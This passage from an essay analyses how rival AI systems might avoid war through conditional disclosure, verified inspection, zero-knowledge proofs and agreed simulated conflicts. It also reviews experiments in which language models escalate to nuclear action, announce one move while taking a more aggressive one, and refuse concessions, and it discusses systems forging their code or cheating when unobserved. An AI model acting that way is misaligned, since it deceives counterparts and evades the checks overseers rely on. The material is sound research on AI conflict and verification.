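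If B could prove its strength without revealing its weak point, unravelling would work again. DiGiovanni and Clifton think such a proof may be difficult for AI systems, because it may not be possible to cleanly separate the parts of a neural network that show its strength from the parts an enemy could exploit.

### Disclosing only to a system that does the same

Both sides usually have something to hide. Suppose A and B are each equally likely to be strong or weak. Systems of equal strength each win half the time, and a strong one beats a weak one 80% of the time. Each side again loses 10 if they fight. Each system also has a hidden flaw that the other would find by inspecting it. If the other system exploited the flaw, it would gain 8 and the victim would lose 25.

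A strong system has a 65% chance of winning against an unknown opponent, so it expects 55 from war. Two strong systems can't both get 55 out of 100. If neither learns more about the other, they fight and get 40 each on average, though both would have preferred an even split. Their average results depend on what they disclose and what they do with it:

| What both systems do | Strong system gets | Weak system gets |
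|---|---|---|
| Disclose nothing and fight | 55 | 25 |
| Disclose, divide the prize by their chances of winning, then exploit each other's flaws | 48 | 18 |
| Disclose, divide the prize by their chances of winning and leave the flaws alone | 65 | 35 |

Both prefer the last row, but once they have disclosed, each could gain 8 by attacking the other's flaw. So A binds itself to a rule. If B is bound by the same rule, A will disclose, divide the prize in proportion to their chances of winning and leave B's flaw alone. Otherwise A will disclose nothing and fight. B gets 65 or 35 if it adopts the rule, but if it adopts any other, it never sees A's secrets and can expect at most 55 or 25 from the war.

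DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, prove that rules like this work in general. In their model, each side learns its own type and then submits a "device" that determines who sees that type and what the side does. These choices can depend on the other sides' devices and on a shared random signal, such as a public coin toss. They can't depend on the others' final actions, because A's action could then depend on B's while B's depended on A's.

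Their result is a folk theorem, which is game theorists' name for a proof that many different outcomes can be stable. An outcome is possible in equilibrium if some joint plan produces it and each side, knowing only its own type, expects at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst. In the example, the worst B can do is fight, which leaves a strong A with 55. Every outcome that wastes nothing and meets this minimum is therefore possible.

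The theorem assumes that the sides start from the same probabilities, each can show either its exact type or nothing, nobody can fake a type, and the devices are binding. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges did not require verified disclosure, but it covered only deals in which no type gains by posing as another. In the example, a weak system would get 65 instead of 35 by posing as a strong one, so the deal requires proof of strength.

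The theorem doesn't determine which deal the sides will choose. In the one-sided example, DiGiovanni and Clifton's split would give B a share equal to its chance of winning, 60 if it is strong and 30 if it is weak. A would then average 58, less than the 60 it gets by making a low offer and risking war. Giving B 55 if it is strong and 25 if it is weak would leave A with an average of 63, and both types of B would still do better than if A made the low offer. If A's device is set to accept only the second deal and B's only the first, each will classify the other side as cheating and the two sides will fight.

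### A program that checks by simulation

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would reject one that differed by a single harmless line. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore describe a program that runs its opponent's program to predict what it will do. But the opponent's program also runs the first program, which runs the opponent's again, and so on forever.

They solve this with an idea from the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without checking. Otherwise it does what the other program would do against it. Eventually a simulated copy cooperates without checking, so the copy simulating it cooperates too, and so on back up the chain to the real programs.

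DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, ϵGroundedFairSIRBot, has to decide both whether to disclose and how to act. It usually works like this:

1. It simulates the other program to see whether that program would disclose. If not, it punishes.
2. If the other program would disclose, it simulates that program's action. It keeps to the deal if the other program would, and punishes otherwise.
3. It discloses only to a program that would disclose in return and would either keep to the deal or help punish a cheat.

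All the copies share the same random numbers, so they skip their checks together. The program also gets no information about how deep in the chain it is, because it could otherwise behave well in simulation and cheat in reality.

A cheat might get lucky and meet the program when it isn't checking. If the most anyone can get is 100, a cheat can gain at most 100 × (1 ÷ (1 − ε)<sup>2</sup> − 1), which is about 2 when ε is 1%. That is less than the 10 a cheat gives up in the two-sided example.

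But a low ε makes the simulations very deep. The chain is certain to end only when two levels in a row skip their checks. If ε is 1%, that takes about 10,000 levels on average. Raising ε to 10% cuts this to 110 levels, but a cheat could then gain as much as 23. Each level also multiplies the number of simulations, so the program is more useful as a proof that the circularity has a solution than as a design. DiGiovanni and Clifton say no current AI system or human institution is transparent enough to meet their assumptions, and they leave open how to build such a program from neural networks.

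### Is this the code that is really running?

A weak system could hand over the code of a stronger, more honest system while running different code. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this problem, but their theorem assumes it doesn't arise.

Even genuine code reveals only part of a system's strength. B can't tell from a copy of A how many chips A runs on, which factories or weapons A controls, or whether A has other copies elsewhere with different instructions. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how AI systems might make believable promises, adds that a system could secretly change something in its surroundings before making itself transparent.

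Sharing code can also reveal secrets that a system meant to disclose only under certain conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that both systems put copies of themselves in a sealed box. The copies read each other's code in full but report only what both have agreed to disclose, and the box deletes its contents if either copy tries to send out anything more. This would protect the systems' hidden flaws, but it wouldn't show that the copy in the box matches the system outside, and both sides would have to trust the box.

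Imperfect inspection can still prevent war. In the one-sided example without the weak point, suppose every weak B submits a forgery. A will offer 50 to any B that passes inspection as long as at least 60% of those that pass are strong, which is the case if fewer than 44% of forgeries pass. Each time a forgery passes, A offers 30 more than it needed to, but nobody fights. A still has to know roughly how often forgeries succeed, and more capable systems may become better at both making and detecting them.

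### Inspectors and trusted chips

*Commitment and credibility* proposes that rivals jointly build an inspector much more capable than any of them, used only to verify promises. If they all watch its construction, none can secretly bias it. A network of trust is an alternative that needs fewer resources. If A can read B because they share components, and B trusts C because of their history, B can vouch for each to the other.

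An inspector's fee has to be less than the expected loss from the fighting it prevents. In the one-sided example, war wastes 20 in 40% of disputes, an average of 8 per dispute, so the two sides should together pay at most that much. Even a more capable inspector might not be able to assess an AI system just by examining its internals. According to the essay, people still can't explain most of what the worm *C. elegans* does from a map of its 302 neurons. An inspector might have to judge a large neural network partly by its history and by inconsistencies in its behaviour, much as people judge each other.

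Hardware attestation addresses forged code more directly. A chip with a built-in secret key signs a statement identifying the software a machine has loaded, and the other side checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. Both sides must trust the manufacturer, and B learns nothing about machines that A doesn't show it.

A also has the chip and can tamper with it. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract keys from Intel server processors and forge their attestations. The attack required physical access to the server, which a system proving its own strength might well have.

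### Proving a capability without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) used one to support their claim that they had designed circuits (sequences of operations) that a future quantum computer could use to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin. One design would need at most 1,200 error-corrected quantum bits. They wanted to warn people without giving criminals the circuits.

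Their checking program took a secret circuit for a central step of the attack, ran it on 9,024 random inputs, tested the answers and counted the resources the circuit used. The proof lets anyone verify that the circuit passed, without revealing the circuit itself.

Such a proof is only as reliable as the program behind it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how outsiders used bugs in the checking program to forge a proof of a better result, though Google has since fixed the bugs and its scientific claims stand. Others had also matched and improved on the circuits Google kept secret within about two months, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026).

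An AI system could use the same method to prove that it had a program able to defeat a test defence, without revealing the program. This partial disclosure would restore unravelling in the weak-point example. But the proof would cover only how a particular program performs on particular inputs. It couldn't show how many drones the system had, or that it had no second, hidden program.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

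On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government. They didn't publish the names of the affected algorithms, their methods, or the exact dates of discovery.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already vouched for a discovery that US agencies announced on 2 December and the companies later said was theirs. The journalist Alexander Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026) quotes the centre's chief technology officer as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". The centre had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. The public can't tell whether British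 experts repeated the work or relied on American checks, so the confirmation may not be independent evidence. People outside these governments and companies have to trust the inspectors, because nobody has published a proof they could check.

A could easily demonstrate a complete attack, without explaining how it works, by breaking a new key that B creates as a challenge. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out about earlier AI results that anyone can confirm an attack that takes a few hours by running it, but a subtle speed-up is much harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help, though experts may still have to check that the theorem proved is the intended one.

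The December findings may not have included an attack that anyone could run. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that the companies called breaking encryption plausible with more computing power. If so, the government had to judge the mathematics instead of just watching a demonstration.

The companies also wanted everyone to replace the vulnerable cryptography, so disclosing the weakness served their purpose. An AI system that hoped to use such a weakness against a rival would have leverage only until the rival fixed it. That might still take months, since Anthropic and OpenAI are rushing to replace their own vulnerable systems and expect to finish in the first half of 2027.

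## Agreeing to accept a simulated outcome

Two AI systems that have shown each other their forces might still disagree about who would win. They could settle the question with an agreed simulation, a model of their conflict that both accept and whose result sets the terms of settlement. They would:

1. agree on a model of the war and on how its result will divide the stake
2. supply the inputs, such as the size and quality of their forces
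3. run the model
4. divide the stake according to the result, without fighting.

The idea comes partly from online discussions of advanced AI, where people often argue that sufficiently rational agents would never go to war because they would agree on the likely outcome and divide their resources in proportion to it. Sceptics reply that a side with secrets worth fighting over might be just as unwilling to enter them into a simulation.

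DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, gives a fuller version, which he calls simulated conflict. The two sides bargain just as they would have otherwise, but if they fail to agree, they honour the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a physical variant in which nations pit drones against each other in battles without casualties to find out who would win a lethal war.

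### One simulated war or many

In the running example, where A has a 0.6 chance of winning a stake of 100, war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B.

In a winner-takes-all design, the two sides run the simulation once and the winner gets everything. Before the run, A expects 60 and B expects 40, so both prefer the simulation to war. But the loser gets nothing, and its real army is intact, so its chance of winning a real war hasn't changed. If B lost the simulation, it could still expect 30 from fighting, and if A lost, it could expect 50, so either would rather fight than accept the result. B would accept defeat only if it expected at least 40 in damage from a war, and A only if it expected at least 60.

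In a proportional design, the two sides run the simulation many times and divide the stake according to the share of simulated wars each side wins. A gets about 60 and B about 40. Each does better than it would by fighting, so the settlement is self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps to it without an outside enforcer. A division at the true odds always has this property if both sides would suffer losses in a war, because each side gets what it would win on average and avoids those losses.

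Both sides prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70 over war, so the estimate doesn't have to be exact. Ten runs would put A's share in this range 67% of the time, and 100 runs would do so 97% of the time.

Risk-averse sides have another reason to prefer the proportional design. In an example from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, the United States and China agree that each has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. If both are risk-averse, there is some guaranteed division that both prefer to the gamble. The same applies to a simulated gamble. If a side's satisfaction grew with the square root of its share, a 60% chance of 100 would be worth the same to it as a certain 36.

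### Contests that inform and contests that only decide

A simulation can persuade a loser to give up everything if it changes what the loser expects from a real war. Suppose B was relying on a new air defence, and the simulation convinces B that A's missiles would get through every time. B lowers its estimate of its chance of winning from 40% to 5%. B now values war at 5 − 10 = −5, so it would concede the whole stake rather than fight, even without enforcement.

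If both sides already know the odds of a war, simulating it once amounts to tossing a weighted coin. If B loses a 60–40 toss, its chance of winning a real war is still 40%. As with the holy site in Clifton's example, the loser has no reason to hand over the prize unless it has made a binding commitment to do so.

A duel between champions has the same weakness, because it reveals little about how the armies behind them would fight. In the biblical story of David and Goliath, Goliath promises that the Philistines will serve the Israelites if he loses, but when David kills him, they run away. Herodotus describes a contest in about 546 BC in which Sparta and Argos each chose 300 men to fight for the district of Thyrea. Two Argives and one Spartan survived. The Argives went home to announce their victory, but the Spartan stayed on the field and stripped the enemy dead, so Sparta claimed victory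 too. The full armies then fought, and Sparta won. Neither story is reliable history, but they show that the loser may break such an agreement, or that the sides may disagree about who lost.

The drone battles that Critch and Russell describe might show which nation would win a real war, or they might only settle the dispute by agreement, depending on what other forces the nations have. If drones would also determine the outcome of a real war, a nation that lost all its drone battles would have good reason to concede. If it had a large army in reserve, it would have less reason to, like the Philistines after Goliath's defeat. Critch and Russell also warn that the technology for such battles isn't far from drones that could kill people on a massive scale.

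Clifton combines a lottery with conditional disclosure. Once B has committed not to exploit A's secrets, A reveals its strength, and the two sides hold a lottery that gives A the same chance of winning as the war would have. They would also have to bind themselves to accept the result.

Two companies' AI agents might be able to make such commitments legally binding. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can check afterward, which courts could enforce through contracts. AI systems that no court controls would be safer with the proportional design.

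The two sides could also run a simulation just to inform themselves, without promising to divide the stake according to its result. But an unfavourable result could then make war more likely, as losing a skirmish sometimes does in Fey's model.

### Bargaining as if the war were real

Replacing real wars with simulated ones could lead the sides to demand more. In Fey's example, where all chances of victory are equally likely and war costs each side 10, A demands 90 and war follows 80% of the time.

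Now suppose that whenever B refuses, they run a simulation that costs each side 1 and divides the stake by the true odds. A has less to lose from a refusal, so by Fey's formula it demands 99, and 98% of disputes go to the simulation:

| | Real war | Simulated war |
|---|---|---|
| A's demand | 90 | 99 |
| Disputes that end in war | 80% | 98% |
| Average loss per dispute | 16 | 2 |
| Average result for each side | 42 | 49 |
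| Result for a B with a 5% chance of winning | 10 | 4 |

Both sides do better on average, but the weakest Bs do worse. Without the agreement, a B with only a 5% chance of winning would get 10, because A's fear of a real war would hold its demand down to 90. The weakest 11% of possible Bs would therefore refuse to take part, and a refusal would suggest to A that B is weak.

DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. He suggests that each side will join the agreement only if joining doesn't change what the other demands, a condition he calls participation independence. In his example, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. A will demand a 50% share, while B will demand 80% and set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Under a safer agreement, they make the same demands, but when these clash, both try to take over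 without using doomsday devices. This avoids the worst outcome, though they are still in conflict.

This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every side at least as well off however each would have bargained. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, construct such changes with "token games", in which the players' moves are just announcements. Binding commitments then turn each pair of announcements into real actions. One example starts from the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each decides whether to dare or swerve:

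| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Token payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Each token payoff is half the original plus 2.5. This doesn't change which choice is better against any opponent, so a player who would have dared in the original game should still dare in the token game. The players don't have to agree on how the original game would have ended, because no result is worse for either of them than the same result in the original game, and most are better.

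The extra payoff comes from another move that player 2 has in the original game, conceding, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose it voluntarily. But if player 1 dares and player 2 swerves in the token game, player 2 concedes in the original game and player 1 transfers 3 to player 2. This leaves player 1 with 5 and player 2 with 3.

By the same logic, the losses in a simulated war must still matter to the sides. A simulated general who loses nothing when his army is destroyed has no reason to surrender, so the simulation would wrongly predict when a real war would end. And if the losing side bears none of the losses it would have suffered in a real war, it has less reason to make a reasonable offer beforehand. The sides could solve both problems by committing to act as though the full losses were real, but each would need a way to check that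 the other was doing so.

Each side also needs its own reason to agree. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes commitments that AI systems able to read each other's code would have reason to adopt. It assumes that the systems commit at the same time and with full credibility, and that their beliefs about each other meet some mild conditions. The commitments guarantee that neither side does worse than if it had conceded everything. This guarantee would be valuable if the alternative were mutual destruction, but it adds nothing in the running example, where war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B and conceding everything is worth 0.

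In a related approach, an AI system adopts a surrogate goal, an extra aim that its owner doesn't care about, such as preventing some harmless event, so that opponents threaten to cause that event instead of threatening something the owner values. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) examines how to build such goals into agents based on language models.

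### When a peaceful procedure can exist

An agreed simulation is one of many procedures two sides might use to avoid war, along with direct negotiation, mediation and arbitration. Fey and Ramsay cover every procedure that leaves both sides free to reject the result. They use the revelation principle, a theorem that lets them draw conclusions about every possible procedure by studying only those in which each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie.

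If both sides know the odds but not each other's costs, a peaceful procedure always exists. In the running example, an arbitrator could offer A 60 and B 40, and both would accept, whatever their costs. Fey and Ramsay also prove that, if a side's costs might be as low as zero, every procedure that always keeps the peace must give each side, on average, a share equal to its chance of winning. A side with lower costs can't get more, because sides with higher costs would then imitate it, and only the risk of war could discourage them.

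It is better for the simulation to estimate only each side's odds of winning. If it also gave a larger share to a side that reported low costs of fighting, every side would report low costs.

When strength is uncertain, Fey and Ramsay show that a procedure can guarantee peace only if:

*c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub> ≥ *p*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub> − 1

Here *p*<sub>A</sub> is the chance that the strongest type of A beats a B of unknown type, and *p*<sub>B</sub> is the chance that the strongest type of B beats an A of unknown type. The costs are shares of the stake.

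In the earlier example, where A and B might each be strong or weak, a strong side has a 65% chance of winning against an unknown opponent, so the right side of the formula is 0.65 + 0.65 − 1 = 0.3. The two sides together lose only 0.2 by fighting, which is less than 0.3, so no procedure can guarantee peace.

A strong side won't settle for less than the 55 it expects from war. If the simulation relies on what the sides report about themselves, a weak side can claim to be strong, and it risks nothing by lying if the procedure never leads to war. The procedure therefore has to give weak and strong sides the same amount on average, which means at least 55 each. That adds up to at least 110, but there is only 100 to divide. A third party could solve the problem by adding 10 to the stake.

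Verifying the inputs solves this problem because a weak side can no longer pass for a strong one. The simulation can then divide the stake 50–50 between equals and 80–20 between a strong side and a weak one. Each side gets 10 more than it would from fighting, even after learning which type it faces. The previous section described how AI systems might verify such inputs and why this would be difficult.

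Partial verification can be enough. Suppose inspectors check enough of each side's forces that the differences still hidden could give a strong side only a 70% chance of beating a weak one, instead of 80%. The strongest type's average chance of winning falls to 60%, and the right side of the formula falls to 0.2, which is just low enough for a procedure to guarantee peace. The sides could divide the stake evenly, since even a strong side would expect no more than 50 from war.

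The two sides could also sign the agreement before either knows how strong it will be. At that point each expects 40 from war on average, so both would accept an even split. But a side that later turned out to be strong would expect 55 from fighting, so it would keep the agreement only if something bound it to.

### Agreeing on the model

Even honest sides with the same data might choose different models. In the 1910s, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed two formulas for comparing armies. His linear law multiplies an army's size by the effectiveness of each unit. His square law, meant for battles where many units can fire at one target, multiplies effectiveness by the square of the army's size.

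Suppose A has 120 units and B has 100, but each of B's units is 30% more effective. B wins by 130 to 120 under the linear law, but A wins by 14,400 to 13,000 under the square law. The two sides could agree on every input and still each have a good argument for the formula that favoured them.

Military experts haven't settled such questions. The Dupuy Institute, which studies past wars, reports the political scientist Stephen Biddle's argument that the main ways of assessing armies are all plausible but empirically unproven. Nobody has found good empirical support for Lanchester's theory, or for the old rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength.

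The two sides can still agree on a deal if their models differ, as long as the forecasts are close enough. If A's model gave A a 65% chance of winning and B's model gave A 55%, they could use the average. If the models gave A 80% and 40%, both sides would rather fight than accept the average.

Critch and Russell point out that a mediator can sometimes get agreement by exploiting such differences in belief, because each party will accept a bet it expects to win. But at least one of them is wrong, so a deal that looks good to both can still treat one of them badly. If that party found this out later, it might want to fight after all.

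Two AI systems might find it easier to agree if they choose a model before they know which side it will favour. They could score several models on past conflicts or small test battles, then use the most accurate. Or each could list the models it would accept, and they could use one that appears on both lists. If the lists didn't overlap and neither system would change its own, they would be arguing over the model instead of the stake.

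### How well models predict real conflicts

Political scientists often measure relative power by the capability ratio, which compares countries' military spending, troops, population and industry. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) found that this ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes barely better than random guessing. These disputes include threats and small clashes as well as wars. Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to build a measure from the same data that predicted outcomes about ten times as well.

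This result is encouraging for an agreed simulation because the data contained more information than the usual formula extracted. But the usual formula predicted almost nothing, so a tenfold improvement can still leave large errors. A model that often predicts which disputes will end in stalemate might also be poor at estimating the odds in a war to the finish, which the two sides need to know.

Lindley and Schildkraut also report that relative power is often a poor predictor of who wins wars. They find that countries that start wars have become less likely to win them, and argue that leaders are miscalculating more. If so, even governments with secret intelligence and much at stake forecast wars badly.

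Two recent wars show that forecasts can overestimate or underestimate a defender. In July 2021, President Biden compared Afghanistan's 300,000 well-equipped troops with about 75,000 Taliban fighters and thought it highly unlikely that the Taliban would overrun the country. They took Kabul five weeks later. In February 2022, American officials warned that Kyiv could fall within days of a Russian invasion, but Ukraine held the city. In both cases, much depended on how willing people were to keep fighting, which is hard to measure beforehand.

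The available data may also make wars look less predictable than conflicts in general. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that if uncertainty causes war, nobody can fully predict which disputes will lead to war, because the causes include whatever the available information doesn't explain. When everyone can see who would win, the weaker side usually gives way, so no war enters the data. A model trained on past wars would therefore learn mostly from conflicts whose winner was hard to predict, just as close lawsuits are the most likely to reach trial in Priest and Klein's theory.

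AI systems might have an advantage over human governments, because it may be possible to simulate an AI agent whose source code is known. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer study games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other. Two AI systems could include copies of themselves in the simulated war and observe whether each would surrender after losing half its forces. This could supply the evidence about willingness to fight that was missing in Afghanistan and Ukraine. But the copies would have to believe the war was real, or at least act as if it were. There are also no past wars between such systems on which to test the model.

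Random events are less of a problem if both sides know about them. A storm that sinks a fleet one time in ten can occur in one simulated war in ten. The model can't include events that neither side has thought of, such as an unknown flaw that disables half of A's drones. But such events don't prevent a settlement if both sides think unforeseen events are as likely to help one side as the other.

A settlement can hold even if the model is wrong, as long as both sides trust it. Suppose the simulation gives A a 75% chance of winning when the true figure is 60%. B accepts 25 because it expects only 15 from war, after subtracting 10 for the damage of fighting. If B later discovers the error, it will expect 30 from war and want to break the deal. An error of less than 10 points wouldn't give B a reason to fight.

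### Secrets that the result gives away

A side might agree to enter its secrets if the simulation kept them hidden and reported only the final odds. But the odds can still give a secret away. Suppose A thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, and the simulation reports 50%. A can infer that B has a hidden weapon or knows of a flaw in A's defences, and can start looking even if it doesn't know which.

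If A finds and repairs the flaw, its chance of winning returns to 90% and war is worth 80 to it. A would then want to break the agreement, because the simulated outcome left it with only 50. Like an attacker that has demonstrated a cyberweapon, B needs either a binding commitment from A or a transfer that A can't reverse. Before they run the simulation, the sides should therefore agree on how to divide the stake for every possible result, and they should make the transfer as soon as the simulation ends.

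A may still prefer to look for flaws before it signs. Suppose there is a 50% chance that B knows of such a flaw. A would get 90 from the simulation if there is no flaw and 50 if there is, for an average of 70. If A could spend 5 to find and repair any flaw beforehand, it would get 90 − 5 = 85. A would therefore want to delay the simulation, while B would want to run it quickly, and the delay would use up resources.

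### Arming for a better result

Even a perfectly accurate simulation could encourage the two sides to build weapons. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) studies a similar effect in peace talks. In its model, each side first secretly decides whether to arm. The sides then make demands and fight if the demands are incompatible.

Suppose the stake is 100 and war would destroy a fifth of it. A strong side has an 80% chance of beating a weak one and a 50% chance of beating another strong one, so fighting is worth 64 to it against a weak side and 40 against a strong one. Compared with an even split, which gives it 50, a strong side gains 14 by fighting a weak opponent and loses 10 by fighting a strong one. It will therefore fight if it thinks its opponent is more than about 42% likely to be weak.

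Talks make war less likely in any given dispute because the sides can learn something about each other's strength. But the danger of war also discourages arming. When talks reduce that danger, more sides arm, and Meirowitz and colleagues find that war becomes more common overall if arming is neither too cheap nor too expensive.

They also describe a kind of mediation that reduces both arming and war. The mediator meets each side privately and then proposes a settlement, which either side can reject. The mediator sometimes keeps a strong side from learning that its opponent is weak, so the strong side accepts less than it would if it knew. This reduces the benefit of being strong, so fewer sides arm. The mediator needs no power to enforce the settlement.

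A fully open simulation does the opposite, because it gives a strong side the full benefit of its strength. Suppose both sides in the earlier two-sided example start out weak and can each spend 20 to become strong. Arming raises a side's share from 50 to 80 if its opponent stays weak, and from 20 to 50 if its opponent arms too. Either way the side gains 30, which is more than the 20 it spends, so both will arm. They still divide the stake evenly, but together they have spent 40 on weapons, twice what a war would have cost them.

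Ordinary bargaining between well-informed sides also rewards strength, so the simulation isn't the only cause of this arms race. Making weapons visible doesn't guarantee peace, either. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models countries that can see each other's weapons and choose how heavily to arm, then whether to fight. If the losses from war are neither very small nor very large, there is always some chance of war. Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether military inspections would lead to more arming or less.

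AI systems could reduce the incentive to build up forces by basing the simulation on the forces they had before anyone proposed it. This would work only once, since both sides would then expect the next dispute to be simulated too and could build up their forces in advance. They could also agree to limit their forces, or let a mediator see the full result and propose less extreme divisions. But the settlement must give a strong side as much as it thinks it could get by fighting.

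The sides might also build whatever the model counts, even if it wouldn't help in a war. If the model gave too much weight to the number of computer chips, a system could buy thousands of obsolete ones and raise its score without becoming much stronger. Its opponent would then have to either waste resources in the same way or accept a smaller share than it could win in a war. If the difference were larger than its expected losses from war, the opponent would do better to ignore the simulation and fight.

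## How language models behave in simulated wars

Researchers can't yet observe a war between autonomous AI systems, but they can simulate one with language models. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a very simple game in which two agents choose each period whether to attack or do nothing. The game ends as soon as either attacks. An agent does best by attacking while the other does nothing. Peace is second best, a mutual attack is third, and doing nothing while the other attacks is worst.

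The game had a limit of ten periods, but agents in the baseline treatment didn't know this. Chupilkin then changed one rule at a time by adding a third agent, telling the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, or letting them send public messages. Four models each played 20 games against copies of themselves under each set of rules. The reported figures imply these rates of war:

| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known length | Messages |
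|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81% | 100% | 43% |

Of the 52 baseline wars, 51 began in the first period, so agents almost never went to war because of something they had learned in earlier periods. They couldn't learn from fighting either, because the first attack ended the game. There was also no hidden strength to discover. Like Fearon's gunslinger example, the game models a commitment problem, not private information.

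Of the 29 baseline games with a peaceful first period, 28 stayed peaceful to the end. The agents may have learned something from the early peace, but 20 of those 28 games were between copies of Sonnet, which never attacked under the baseline rules. Those 20 probably reflect how Sonnet tends to play more than anything it learned.

Allowing agents to send messages reduced war, but apparently not because of the messages' content. The whole difference arose in the first period, when 33 wars began, compared with 51 in the baseline, and agents couldn't read each other's messages until the second period. The prospect of talking may have made the agents more peaceful, or the mention of messages in the prompt may have been enough.

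### Nuclear crises

The two best-known early experiments date from 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which eight agents led imaginary countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated early on, sometimes suddenly, and that most of them occasionally took violent or nuclear action. In the other experiment, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that language models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

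Later models have followed more consistent strategies over longer games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model forecast its opponent's next move, announced its own, and then chose an action that could differ from its announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's announcement and action only afterwards.

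Payne scored the possible actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models couldn't see these scores. An announcement counted as honest if it was within 50 points of the action the model took. By this measure, GPT-5.2 was honest 75% of the time, Claude 72% and Gemini 50%. Claude usually did what it had announced when it took mild actions, but 70% of its actions scored between 200 and 500 were more aggressive than announced. Its opponents didn't adapt, even though they could see what it had announced and done over the previous five turns.

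In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne classes as tactical nuclear use. That figure includes every action from 450 upwards, two of which only threaten cities, so the share of games with an actual nuclear strike may be lower. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that the game's random accidents escalated.

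The 30 options included eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model chose was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices. When one side took a nuclear action, which could be just a threat, the other became less aggressive on the next turn only 25% of the time.

The rules probably explain part of this. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded therefore lost territory and got nothing in return, because the sides had no way to agree on a division that would end the crisis. The result should still worry anyone who expects language models to back down by default, but it doesn't show that they would refuse a good settlement.

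Payne's game allows more learning than Chupilkin's, but only about resolve. Every turn, the models saw an assessment of both sides' military power, so they had little reason to fight to find out who was stronger, but they did draw conclusions from each other's behaviour. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that its opponents escalated freely, and it lost all four it played against other models. It won six out of eight games with a deadline. In one of these, it mostly held back for 18 turns, then ordered several nuclear strikes on a turn when Gemini predicted a conventional offensive.

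Gemini had good evidence of how GPT-5.2 behaved with plenty of turns left, but not of how it would behave when few remained. The deadline may not have been the only reason GPT-5.2's behavior changed, because the games with deadlines also used different stories. In one, each leader was told that whoever struck first would probably survive.

Payne also recorded each model's forecast of its opponent's next action every turn, which is close to the data needed to test the theory. The forecasts missed by an average of 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. But these averages cover whole games, so they can't show whether forecasts improved as evidence accumulated. The models also didn't forecast who would win.

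### Offers between battles

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) comes closer to representing war as a costly process. In it, 15 models played 54 matches in which each side tries to destroy the other's base, either with tanks or by collecting enough uranium to launch a nuclear weapon. Neither side can see the other's uranium stockpile. The sides can exchange messages, propose peace or a ceasefire, or issue an ultimatum demanding surrender.

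The models made many offers and refused nearly all of them. They accepted one of 14 peace proposals, three of 46 ceasefires and three of 59 ultimatums. A nuclear launch decided 46 of the 54 matches.

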